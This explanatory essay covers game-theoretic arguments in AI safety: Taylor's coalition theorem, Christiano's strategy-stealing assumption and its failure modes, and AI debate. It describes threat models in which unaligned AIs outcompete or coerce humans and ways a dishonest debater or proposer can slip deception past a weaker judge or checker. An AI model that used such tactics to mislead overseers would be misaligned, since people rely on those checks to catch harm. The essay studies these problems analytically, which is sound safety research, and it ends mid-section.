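3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is a value v that the row copy can guarantee and that the column copy can hold it to. If v were negative, the column copy could hold the row copy below 0. If v were positive, the row copy could hold the column copy below 0. Both are impossible, so v = 0.

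The second step provides a reply to each opposing strategy, and the minimax theorem turns this into one strategy that works against all of them. If the table is small enough to write down, a computer can find that strategy quickly by linear programming. In the example, each copy should tell the truth with probability 1/6, lie with probability 1/2 and be obscure with probability 1/3. This mix has an average payoff of exactly 0 against any of the three ways of arguing. With language models, however, each row would be a complete policy for a whole conversation, so nobody could write out the table.

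The theorem guarantees an even contest, so the value is zero with the judge in the table and with the two judges below, but it does not determine which kind of argument wins. If a better judge saw through obscure arguments, so that truth beat them by 3, both copies should always tell the truth. If a gullible judge preferred the falsehood to the truth by 2, and the other scores stayed as in the table, both should always lie.

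Brandl's main result shows that symmetry does little to favour any particular strategy. Suppose the scores in a symmetric game with three actions are drawn from independent normal distributions centred on zero. Each action has a 1 in 4 chance of being the only one worth playing, and there is a 1 in 4 chance that the best strategy mixes all three. If one of the actions is telling the truth, the best strategy therefore excludes it half the time. With eleven actions, the chance that truth alone is best is 1 in 1,024. Real judges do not score at random, but any advantage for the truth has to come from their scoring rather than from symmetry.

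Assigning the two roles at random can make an asymmetric game symmetric, as *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games* (2017) explains. Each player's strategy then specifies how to play both roles. Suppose one copy of an AI proposes actions and another checks them, and the proposer's role is worth v to the copy that holds it while the checker's role is worth −v. Before the draw, each copy expects ½v − ½v = 0, whatever v is. The lottery is therefore fair to both copies even if the proposer can always get a harmful action past the checker. People who rely on the checker need to know v, but it cancels out of the symmetry argument.

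### Other meanings of strategy-stealing

AI safety researchers often use the term "strategy-stealing" for something other than Nash's proof. *Disentangling Perspectives On Strategy-Stealing in AI Safety* (2021) argues that the game-theoretic concept "basically never applies in a direct sense" to the situations where they invoke it, and recommends keeping only its intuitions about competition. Besides the lack of symmetry, the post points out that people could not easily work out an unaligned AI's strategy even with the same actions available. One of the uses it discusses is in Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), which is about humans and AIs competing for influence over the future.

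Evan Hubinger, who mentored that post, uses the term for a property of a single AI system or training procedure. In *Operationalizing Compatibility With Strategy-Stealing*, he calls a system compatible with strategy-stealing if it is about equally good at pursuing any of the goals people might give it. He measures how good it is at each goal in bits of optimisation power. A system has 10 bits for a goal if it does as well as a random pick from the best 1/1,024 of possible actions, and 2 bits if it does as well as a random pick from the best quarter. Compatibility requires the number of bits to vary little from goal to goal.

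Hubinger's example is an AI that faithfully tries to do whatever Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, tells it. If it is much better at making money for Google than at putting the world in a good state, Pichai might give it a lot of power to make money, at the expense of his other values. This is a real concern about oversight, but it involves no opponent and no stolen strategy. Being equally good at pursuing every goal also doesn't make a system safe or useful by itself, since a system with only 2 bits of optimization power for each goal would have that property too.

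The conclusion of *Disentangling Perspectives* holds for an overseer facing an AI, where a proof like Nash's does not apply. It is too broad for two copies of one model, where symmetry does prove that neither has an advantage. Guaranteeing truthful or safe behaviour would also require proving that, under the judge being used, a truthful copy can always do at least as well as an untruthful one.

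## Aligned and unaligned AIs competing for resources

An overseer and an AI have different moves, so neither can steal the other's strategy. AIs that compete with each other for money, land or computing power may be much more alike. Suppose most of these AIs are aligned, meaning that they try to do what their users want, and the rest are not. If both kinds can gather resources in the same ways, a symmetry argument shows that the aligned majority can expect a large share of the total. Unlike Nash's proof for Hex, this argument also provides the policy, which is to copy the unaligned AIs, but the aligned AIs can follow it only if they know what to copy.

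### A game with a fixed total

The argument comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares are never negative and add up to one. Each player chooses an action, and the shares depend on everyone's actions and on a fact X that the players may not know. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a group of players who choose their actions together, possibly at random.

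For example, suppose 100 AIs each send one mining rig to one of 1,000 sites. All the ore is at a single site, numbered X. The AIs whose rigs go there split the ore equally. If no rig goes there, all 100 AIs get equal shares. The 75 aligned AIs form one coalition, and the 25 unaligned AIs form another.

### Why copying works

Taylor's theorem applies to any whole number k from 1 upwards. If a coalition has at least k/(k+1) of the players and knows its rivals' policy, it can expect at least k/(k+1) of the total, whatever X is. With 75 players against 25, k is 3 and the proof goes as follows:

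1. The 75 divide into three teams of 25.
2. Each team follows the rivals' policy but makes its own random choices. If the rivals toss a coin and all go either to site 204 or to site 617, each aligned team tosses its own coin and does the same.
3. Four teams of 25 are now following the same policy independently. The game is symmetric, so all four expect the same share.
4. Four equal shares that add up to no more than one are at most 1/4 each. The rivals therefore expect at most 1/4, which leaves at least 3/4 for the majority.

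In general, m rivals face a majority of at least km players. The majority forms k teams of m, and any players left over can do anything. If the rivals expect a share E, so does each team. Therefore (k+1)E is at most 1. The majority expects 1 − E, which is at least k/(k+1).

The majority never needs to find out where the ore is. By copying its rivals, it benefits from their geological survey if the survey is good, and a bad survey misleads all four teams equally. The result interested Taylor, who wanted aligned AIs to be able to compete even without good prior beliefs about X, for this reason.

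The theorem guarantees only an average. If each of the four teams had an equal chance of taking everything, the aligned AIs would get 3/4 of the total on average but have a 1 in 4 chance of getting nothing.

### Sixty against forty

When a majority of 60 AIs faces 40 others, it can form only one full team of 40, with 20 left over, so the theorem guarantees the majority only half of the total. The guarantee rises each time the majority is large enough to form another full team.

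| Aligned AIs | Unaligned AIs | Full teams | Guaranteed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 66 | 34 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 67 | 33 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 75 | 25 | 3 | 3/4 |
| 90 | 10 | 9 | 9/10 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 99/100 |

In some games, no policy can get the 60 their proportional share. In 2017 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong found a symmetric game in which a minority can make the majority lose, and a commenter simplified it. In the simplified version, five people each pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group splits the money. If all five pick the same colour, nobody pays.

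Suppose two of the players form a pair, and one picks red while the other picks blue. The other three lose whatever they do:

- If all three pick blue, four blue players pay a dollar each to the one red player. The pair receives $4 and pays $1, so the three lose $3.
- If two pick blue and one picks red, three blue players pay a dollar each, and the two red players get $1.50 each. The pair gains 50 cents and the three lose 50 cents.

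Swapping the colours changes nothing, and the three don't benefit from seeing the pair's choices first. The game becomes unit-sum if everyone starts with a dollar and payoffs are counted as shares of the $5. The three can then get at most $2.50, exactly half. Taylor's theorem guarantees three players out of five that much, so no better guarantee holds for all symmetric games. In a larger version with 40 colours, where the rarest colours win, 40 players can limit the other 60 to half by each choosing a different colour.

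The majority loses because it has an odd player out. Two of the three can copy the pair by picking one of each colour and also gain 50 cents, but the third player then loses a dollar.

### What a minority can guarantee

A minority has no comparable guarantee. Taylor proves this with a game in which each player names a number, and those who name the most popular number split the total equally. Suppose there are 1,000 numbers, and 60 of 100 AIs secretly draw one at random and all name it, which guarantees that it is the most popular. Each of the other 40 AIs has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming it too, so together they expect less than 0.1% of the total. Their expected share approaches zero as the number of choices grows.

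Knowing the majority's policy doesn't help the 40, because the policy is to draw a number at random. Copying it wouldn't help them either, since a block of 40 is too small to make its own number the most popular.

The game also shows that a majority can sometimes do far better than Taylor's theorem guarantees. But if most of the powerful AIs were unaligned, the aligned ones could be left with almost nothing.

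### What the majority has to know

Taylor's theorem guarantees a reply to each rival policy, which is a weaker result than guaranteeing one policy that works against all of them. The majority has to know how the rivals choose, though not what they choose. In the mining example, it needs to know that they toss a coin between sites 204 and 617, but not how the coin lands.

This information may be hard to get, since Taylor notes that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. But the copying policy doesn't require the whole majority to keep a secret. Each of the three teams of 25 needs only its own shared coin toss, so no team needs more coordination than the rivals already have.

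Taylor considers it a major problem that the best action in the real world depends on an agent's circumstances. If an unaligned AI digs for iron under its own factory, an aligned AI whose factory stands on sand gains nothing by doing the same. It would have to copy how the unaligned AI turned its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor points out that it isn't obvious how to interpret another agent's policy as a method for doing this.

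### One policy against every rival

The minimax theorem sometimes removes the need to know the rivals' policy. Whatever the majority doesn't get goes to its rivals, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Let r(p, q) be the majority's expected share when it follows policy p and the rivals follow policy q. With 75 players against 25, by Taylor's theorem, for every q there is some p with r(p, q) ≥ 3/4. If the number of possible actions is finite, the minimax theorem can then give a single randomised p that guarantees an expected share of at least 3/4 against every q.

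But this requires the majority to know how likely each value of X is, and the rivals must not know more. In the mining game, the majority has 75 rigs for 1,000 sites, so under any policy some site gets an average of 0.075 rigs or fewer. If the ore is there and a survey leads all 25 rivals to it, the majority expects less than 0.3% of the ore. Copying the rivals would have given it 75%, because their policy reveals where the ore is. If every site is equally likely and nobody has a survey, a single policy guarantees the majority an average of 75% of the ore. So the majority can do without knowledge of its rivals only if it has the prior beliefs about X that Taylor wanted to avoid relying on.

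The majority must also be able to randomise as a group. In the number-naming game, if 60 AIs each drew a number separately, they would scatter across the 1,000 numbers, and 40 rivals who all named 7 would take nearly everything. If the 60 agreed on a fixed number in advance and the rivals found out, the rivals could name it too and take 40%. *Synchronous vs. Asynchronous Coalitions in Multiplayer Games, with Applications to Guts Poker* (Buck, Babyak and colleagues, 2024) studies this difference in symmetric games where everyone else forms a coalition against one player. In these games, what the coalition can achieve depends on whether its members communicate fully or only partly. A policy that works against every rival may therefore require all 75 AIs to share a secret, whereas copying does not require one.

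Even when such a policy exists, finding it may be infeasible, because linear programming needs the full table of results. With only ten sites, there are about 370 billion ways to distribute 75 rigs and about 52 million ways to distribute 25, so the table has roughly 2 × 10^19 entries. Linear programming is far too slow at this size unless the game has enough structure to allow a shortcut.

### Applying the argument to the world

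Christiano applied Taylor's theorem, with k = 99, to the long-run future. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI controls 1%. If the humans form 99 groups, and each group gains influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry the humans should end up with 99% of the influence.

To apply the game's argument to the real world, Christiano needs what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, for every strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would capture "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible if people can decide later what to use it for. This matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that only wants paperclips does.

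The assumption is most plausible for gathering resources. An aligned AI can run the same kind of business as an unaligned one and put the profits in a different bank account. Some strategies work only for the larger side. For example, a minority cannot copy a majority whose members favour each other in business, though a majority can copy a minority that does this. Christiano says there is no clean argument for the assumption in general. A parliament with obscure rules, for instance, might allow manoeuvres that help one set of values and that nobody with other values can use.

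He concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on while people study the ways it could fail. He meant to use it as a premise in arguing that a particular method of aligning AI would lead to an acceptable outcome. In the comments, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pointed out that such an argument also requires that people can get most of what they really want by first gathering influence and deciding later how to use it.

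Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned how people would come to hold 99% of the resources. He usually worries about scenarios in which people fail to solve alignment but deploy AI anyway. He would then expect unaligned AIs to get most of the resources, in which case Taylor's theorem would not guarantee humans anything.

### Eleven ways the assumption could fail

Christiano lists eleven possible failures. Lukas Finnveden sorted most of them into three groups: some goals make it easier to gather influence, the total amount of influence is not fixed, or humans want things other than influence. The table adapts his grouping to the premises of Taylor's argument and adds the two failures Finnveden left out.

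| Premise that fails | Failure | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides have the same strategies | AI alignment | People can build AIs that want paperclips, but not AIs that want what people want |
| Both sides have the same strategies | Other alignment problems | Institutions that pursue simple metrics outgrow those that don't |
| Both sides have the same strategies | Human fragility | An AI threatens to release a plague that cannot hurt it |
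| Both sides have the same strategies | Persuasion as fragility | A rival manipulates the person whose wishes an aligned AI follows |
| Both sides have the same strategies | Asymmetric persuasion | A simple ideology wins converts more easily than subtle values |
| Both sides have the same strategies | Unity and coordination | AIs with explicit goals form an efficient bloc, and humans cannot |
| The total is fixed | Value-sensitive bargaining | A group with 1% of the resources threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half |
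| The total is fixed | Recklessness | A group gambles with extinction because it doesn't mind extinction |
| Players want only influence | Other preferences | People spend most of their resources on the present |
| Players keep their goals | Value drift | Later generations want different things |
| Unclear | Simulations | Much of a civilisation's impact comes through simulations of it |

Some failures belong in more than one group. Finnveden points out that people value staying alive and in touch with the world for its own sake, so fragility and persuasion are also problems for the premise that players want only influence.

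Christiano considers AI alignment the most important case in which the assumption fails. If any sufficiently smart AI will want to fill the universe with paperclips, then building one is a good strategy for someone who wants paperclips but useless to everyone else. The assumption therefore can't show that alignment is solvable. It concerns how well people would do if they had aligned AIs as capable as the unaligned ones.

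He worries less about value drift between generations, partly because today's values came from many generations succeeding one another. Recklessness also seems a minor problem to him, because he thinks extinction is much easier to cause on purpose than by accident. In reply to a comment, he agreed that people who want a barren universe also have an advantage. He has no firm view on bargaining but can imagine it being a serious problem. The majority can't copy a minority's threat to destroy the world if the majority would lose far more by carrying it out.

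Coordination problems might be easier to fix. Human groups that don't yet know what they want could pool their resources and divide the proceeds, or hold a lottery in which one group wins control of the whole pool. They could also agree in advance to let a vote overrule certain uses of the pool. Christiano expects these methods to work best among people who broadly trust each other.

An unaligned AI that is more patient than humans can gain influence out of proportion to its resources. If an AI with 1% of the resources spends all of it on influencing the future, while humans spend only a tenth of their 99% that way, the AI accounts for 1 part in 10.9 of this spending and might end up with about 9% of the influence. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority could reduce by taxing savings.

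### Having a strategy and copying one

As commenters have pointed out, the assumption requires only that a strategy as good as the opponent's exists. Some objections instead treat it as advice to watch the opponent and imitate it. That advice would fail in a duel between two equally fast gunmen, because a man who waited to see the other's strategy could be shot before he copied it. But an equally good strategy does exist in the duel, since either man could shoot first.

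An unaligned AI that controls very few resources might hide until it is ready for a decisive strike. People could have a strategy that works, which is to strike first with far greater resources, but its existence wouldn't help them if they didn't know they had an opponent.

Christiano imagines an aligned AI that finds good strategies by the same kind of procedure the unaligned AI used, rather than by literally copying the unaligned AI's strategies. Taylor's theorem requires people to know the unaligned AI's policy, but in Christiano's proposal they would instead need an aligned AI that plans equally well.

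Wei Dai doubted that an AI could both plan this well and leave people in charge. Someone playing chess against a superhuman AI may realise that it is taking the better positions, but can only remedy this by handing every move to another AI that plays purely to win, whatever the person would have preferred along the way. Christiano replied to an earlier version of this worry that an aligned AI could look for a strategy useful for many long-term goals. If its user expects the resources other agents are gathering to be more valuable, it can gather those instead.

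### A game in which the cautious player gives up

Wei Dai later constructed a game in which strategy-stealing fails because the players' interests partly overlap. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win. A values its own victory at 3, a victory by B at 2, and a loss by both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and any other result at 0.

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win. If A passes, B has the same three options and a 60% chance of winning if it presses. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

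Backward induction starts with B. Pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, while passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering is worth 0, so B will press if it gets the chance. A can therefore predict what follows each of its own options:

| A's choice | What happens | Average value to A |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 60% A wins, 40% both lose | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| Pass | B presses: 60% B wins, 40% both lose | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 |
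| Surrender | B wins | 2 |

A surrenders, although it moves first and has the same options as B. It could use B's strategy of pressing the button and have the same 60% chance of winning, but by its own values that is worse than letting B win. So a strategy for capturing similar influence exists, as Christiano assumes, but the more cautious player prefers not to use it. Negotiation wouldn't help A either, because nobody takes a risk and any outcome better for one player would be worse for the other.

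The result depends on how much A values a victory by B. If A valued it at less than 1.8, A would press the button. The game therefore fits rival companies or countries better than it fits humans facing an AI whose goals are worthless to them, because rivals might prefer the other side's victory to a catastrophe. Humans facing such an AI would be choosing a 40% chance of losing everything because surrender would be even worse.

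### Whether the total is really fixed

Wei Dai concluded that strategy-stealing has too much influence on AI safety researchers, because the world in general, and technological races in particular, are not unit-sum. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the situation would be close to unit-sum if alignment were almost completely solved. People who care about the long run care mostly about resources that will be used in the distant future, and their total is nearly fixed, with a few exceptions. He added that these people might still have to defend themselves in unpleasant ways, such as living in a sealed bunker with little exposure to outside ideas.

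Wei Dai answered that the total isn't fixed if competitors can destroy or waste it. He gave a simple model in which two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. If A spends an amount a of its resources on the race and B spends b, A ends up with

0.5 − a + a/(a + b).

A does best when the last unit it spends wins one unit of the second galaxy, which happens when b/(a + b)² = 1. The players are in the same position, so a = b, and both equal 0.25. Each spends half of its original resources and gets half of the new galaxy, for a total of 0.75. If both had spent only a token amount, each would have had almost 1.

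Greenblatt was not sure such races would be so wasteful. It seemed to him that a colonist could use a tiny fraction of its resources to send out a huge number of probes at close to the maximum speed, so using more would gain almost nothing. Wei Dai thought that the extra resources could still build more colony ships and warships. Their disagreement is about physics and military technology, and neither claimed to have settled it.

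A race like this preserves the symmetry in Taylor's proof, since each team in the majority can still get as much as the rivals by copying them. Only the last step of the proof needs a fixed total of resources. Without one, the aligned AIs, as the majority, would still get at least k/(k+1) of whatever is left. The button game lacks this symmetry because its players value the outcomes differently, so the one that minds a disaster more gives way.

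In Finnveden's grouping, only two of the eleven failures, bargaining and recklessness, occur because the total isn't fixed. A participant in the discussion with Wei Dai made a similar count, and said that people who mention strategy-stealing usually want to know specifically why it might fail and how much each reason matters. Used this way, the assumption is a checklist, and one more counterexample doesn't refute it.

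Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, finds it plausible that humans with aligned AIs would keep their share if the assumption were true, but he rejects the assumption. He argues that unaligned AIs could use wars, pandemics and food shortages against humans, who could not use them against the AIs. Humans would also quarrel and be held back by laws and customs, and their AIs might be less capable because of the precautions that keep them safe. Byrnes agrees with most of Christiano's list but, unlike Christiano, concludes from it that the assumption is more or less completely false and not worth using.

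The main difference is that Christiano treats strategy-stealing as a default and studies the exceptions, while Byrnes thinks the exceptions are the normal case. Taylor's theorem can't settle this disagreement, because symmetry is one of its premises.

### Values that help or hinder

In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked whether good values would still be at a disadvantage if technical alignment were solved. He separates two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In an arms race, both sides would prefer fewer weapons, so both can gain by making and keeping an agreement. But if one side's values give it a competitive advantage, that side has no reason to agree to give the advantage up.

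His main example is an agent he calls a locust, which values consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. It would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, and pointing out the waste would not persuade it to stop. An AI that wants paperclips, by contrast, needs matter to make them, so it has a reason to save matter and could agree with humans not to waste galaxies in a race.

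More familiar values could also create a disadvantage. An agent that refuses to lie or steal could lose to one that is willing to. The most effective strategy might involve suffering, and an agent that minds suffering would be less willing to use it. An agent that doesn't care what its successors will value can save the resources it would otherwise spend on controlling them. Even an agent that never stops to consider whether it is making a mistake may get ahead of one that does.

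When an audience member objected that such asymmetries could favour either side, Carlsmith partly agreed. Anyone looking for a counterexample can give the rival whatever values produce one, and it would be very surprising if no possible set of values had an advantage over good ones, but real competitors may never include a locust. He also doubts that there is a single scale of competitiveness, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

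The harm locusts could do depends on whether it is easier to attack or to defend in space. A commenter on the talk thought there was perhaps an 80% chance that defence has the advantage, and estimated that ignoring locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. The commenter thought two other dangers might be comparable. One is a race to launch space probes, which would disadvantage anyone who wanted time to think. The other is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread outwards and destroy everything it reached. If agents could trigger it deliberately, even one with very few resources could threaten everyone else.

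A majority doesn't have to match such strategies because, as Christiano notes, it can stop a minority from doing something bad. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of this, such as a ban on creating agents with locust-like values or limits on military power and expansion into space. He also finds the prospect frightening, because an authority strong enough to enforce these limits everywhere could become tyrannical or prevent people from learning and experimenting. To prevent vacuum decay, enforcement might have to reach every place where somebody could trigger it.

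## Debate between AIs with unlimited computing power

When two copies of one model argue before a judge, they are equally matched, so any advantage for the truth has to come from the rules and the judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes rules that might provide that advantage. Two AIs argue about a question, and a judge much weaker than either of them picks the winner. In a mathematical version of this game, the AI defending the correct answer always has a winning strategy, but it may need unlimited computing power to play it.

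### How a debate works

Both AIs see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In training, the verdict serves as the reward in a zero-sum game.

Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are asked where the judge should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each debater raises the point most likely to win instead of listing everything about the two places, so the judge follows one path through a tree of arguments that may be far too big to read.

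Debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues regard this as an open empirical question when the judge is a person. For some idealised judges, they could prove that the honest debater wins.

### The formula behind the game

Replace the human judge with a fast computer program H, which reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs 1 if Alice wins. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can force a win exactly when

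∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1.

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every", so the formula means that there is a statement x such that, for every reply y, the judge sides with Alice. Each further statement adds another ∃ or ∀, and longer debates can settle harder questions.

| Statements | Alice can force a win if | Questions the judge can settle |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) = 1 | P: those a computer can answer fast |
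| One | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP: those whose solutions it can check fast |
| Two | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | One level above NP |
| A number that grows moderately with q | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE: those it can answer with a reasonable amount of memory |

The last row follows from a standard theorem of complexity theory. For every yes-or-no problem in PSPACE, there is a fast program H that makes the long formula true exactly when the answer is yes. So if Alice argues for yes, she has a winning strategy when the answer is yes, and Bob has one when it is no. Backward induction guarantees that one of the debaters can force a win in a finite game like this, and the choice of H ensures that it is the one with the correct answer.

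Counting primes shows how a weak judge can catch a lie. There are six primes up to 16, but suppose Alice claims there are seven. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and Bob picks which half to examine next.

| Round | Alice's claims | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 primes from 1 to 8, 3 from 9 to 16 | 9 to 16 |
| 2 | 1 prime from 9 to 12, 2 from 13 to 16 | 13 to 16 |
| 3 | 1 prime from 13 to 14, 1 from 15 to 16 | 15 to 16 |
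| 4 | 15 is prime, 16 is not | 15 |

The judge only has to check that Alice's numbers add up and that 15 is 3 × 5. Because her total is wrong, at least one of her two claims is wrong in every round. If she had told the truth, Bob would have had no false claim to challenge.

For all numbers up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate takes about 1,000 rounds, which a patient judge could follow. But to pick the correct half, Bob has to know how many primes it really contains. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take roughly 2^500 steps, or about 3 × 10^150. An honest winning strategy exists, but Bob may have to solve the whole problem to play it. Finding the best statement in debates of this kind is PSPACE-hard in general, like finding the winning first move in Bodwin and Grossman's games.

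Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. The theorem also lets the designer choose a judge to suit the problem, but a human judge may believe a false opening statement and ignore every argument against it.

"AI safety via debate" reports an experiment with a small neural network as the judge. Two players saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and each named a digit, one honestly and one falsely. They took turns revealing single pixels to the judge, which saw only six. The judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels, but the honest player won 88.9% of the debates. The players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and had full access to the judge, so their play was close to optimal in a very small game.

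A strategy-stealing argument applies to the same experiment. The judge sees only the final set of pixels, so a player who could win by moving first can also win by moving second, using the same strategy one turn late. Consistent with this, the honest player won slightly more often when moving second (90.4% against 87.4%). But the argument only compares the two move orders, so it gives no reason to expect the honest player to win. The experimenters had to run the games to find that out.

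### A lie that nobody can locate

A debater with limited computing power may know that its opponent is lying without being able to find the lie. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. They illustrated it with the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two secret primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself.

A computer can quickly prove that a large number such as RSA-2048 has factors without finding them. If a number N is prime and greater than 2, then 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, but the calculation doesn't reveal that its factors are 7 and 13. (A remainder of 1 would not have proved that 91 is prime, because some composite numbers also leave a remainder of 1.) For RSA-2048, a similar test takes a few thousand multiplications.

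Now suppose Alice claims that RSA-2048 is prime. If it weren't, it would have a factor no larger than its square root, which is about 1.6 × 10^308. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, describes how she can then split the range up to that square root into, say, a million intervals and claim that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. Bob knows that one is false, but neither he nor Alice knows which.

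If Bob picks an interval at random, he will almost certainly pick a true claim. Guessing the right half each round is no better, because he would need about 1,024 correct guesses to reach the factor. A winning strategy certainly exists, because one of the intervals does contain a factor, but if Bob had a fast way to choose the right half every time, he could use it to factor RSA-2048.

A computer trying 10^24 candidates a second would need about 5 × 10^276 years to search the whole range. Real factoring methods are much faster, but nobody has published the factors of RSA-2048. The public record is RSA-896, which has 270 digits. An Anthropic researcher factored it in September 2026 using Claude and idle graphics processors, as Ivezic (2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), an anonymous tracking site, attributes the year's records to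 better engineering and estimates that factoring RSA-2048 with the same method would take about 3.5 × 10^10 times as much work.

In *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)*, Rousseau (2026) proved that an algorithm that makes no random choices can factor every N in time that grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of N. The previous bound was roughly N^(1/5). The new bound still allows the time to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of digits, so it does not make RSA-2048 easy to factor.

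On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly disclosed that researchers at both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The strongest AI systems may therefore be able to do more than is publicly known. A fast factoring method would let Bob find the false interval, so this example would no longer work, but Alice could use some other search that neither side can finish.

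Barnes and Christiano doubted that this lie would fool a judge for long. Bob might be able to explain that testing whether a number is prime is easy but finding its factors is hard, so his failure to find the flaw in Alice's argument means little. They were more worried about arguments in which the judge does not see such a difference in difficulty.

### Experiments with human debaters

The problem came up in practice before anyone had trained AIs to debate in natural language. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had people with a good grasp of physics debate in front of judges who knew less. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe the set-up. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. Judges had at most ten minutes, and the team wanted them to be right more than 90% of the time. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays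 the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

At first, dishonest debaters got away with dodging questions and using words ambiguously. The team added rules that narrowed each debate to one specific claim and let debaters question a copy of their opponent from earlier in the debate, with a teammate standing in for the copy. These changes helped, but dishonest debaters could still build a large argument with a small flaw that the honest side could not find. Barnes and Christiano report that, as far as they could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying.

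They also give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To support a false statement S, choose a claim P that seems as likely to be true as false, and assert two things:

- If P is true, then S is true.
- If the previous assertion is true, then S is true.

Alice can split a false statement S into two assertions, "if P, then S" and "if not P, then S", which together imply S. If P is true, only the first assertion is false, and if P is false, only the second is. Alice can then split each assertion in the same way, using a new claim each time. A true assertion always splits into two true ones, and a false assertion into one true and one false. After ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false. A debater who cannot tell whether the chosen claims are true has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming the false one.

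Honest arguments in the experiments looked much the same. The partial examples that Barnes and Christiano published had around 30 claims, even though less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to side with the honest debater on it. In reply to a reader, Barnes and Christiano said they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. A few capable people repeatedly got stuck, but the experiments don't show how often trained AIs would.

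Bob could defend against this by setting a test. He multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice, who has not seen the debate, which interval contains a factor. If the copy can't tell, Alice's claim to know what is in all million intervals is hard to believe. This only works if Bob can make test questions that look just like the real ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives a cryptographic puzzle for which nobody can feasibly make a test question with a known answer, so the defence does not work in general.

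### Doubly-efficient debate

Alice's lie about RSA-2048 works because she decides how to break up the question. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, take that decision away from her. Everyone agrees in advance on a program that answers the question. The program can be a list of instructions in ordinary language, and some steps can call for human judgement. The simplest version of the debate then has three steps:

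1. Alice writes out every step of the program's run, ending with the answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step. If it is right, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does.

Suppose the program computes the remainder when 2^90 is divided by 91, using repeated squaring with an extra doubling where needed. Alice wants the result to be 1, so that 91 looks as if it might be prime.

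| Power | 2^1 | 2^2 | 2^5 | 2^11 | 2^22 | 2^45 | 2^90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True remainder | 2 | 4 | 32 | 46 | 23 | 57 | 64 |
| Alice's remainder | 2 | 4 | 32 | 46 | 23 | 90 | 1 |

Alice's last step is correct if we accept the one before it, because 90² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 91. Bob runs the program himself, sees that his row first differs from Alice's at 2^45, and points the judge to that step. The judge works out 2 × 23² = 1,058, which leaves a remainder of 57 instead of Alice's 90, so Bob wins. Unlimited computing power would not have helped Alice, since nobody can get from a correct start to a wrong answer without a wrong step.

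In general, if the program takes T steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than T, whichever side it is on. The judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however large T is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn, with an instruction to leave out clearly flawed studies. Alice documents every decision, Bob disputes the exclusion of one study, and people look only at that study.

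People may disagree about whether the study is flawed, so in a second version Alice states the probability that a person would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the verdict more reliable.

This version also assumes that small errors don't build up. If each judgement's probability shifts by at most some small amount, the probability of the final answer must shift by at most K times as much. The number of judgements grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. With K = 1, the published protocol still has the judge collect about 20 million answers on the disputed step.

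### The price of writing everything out

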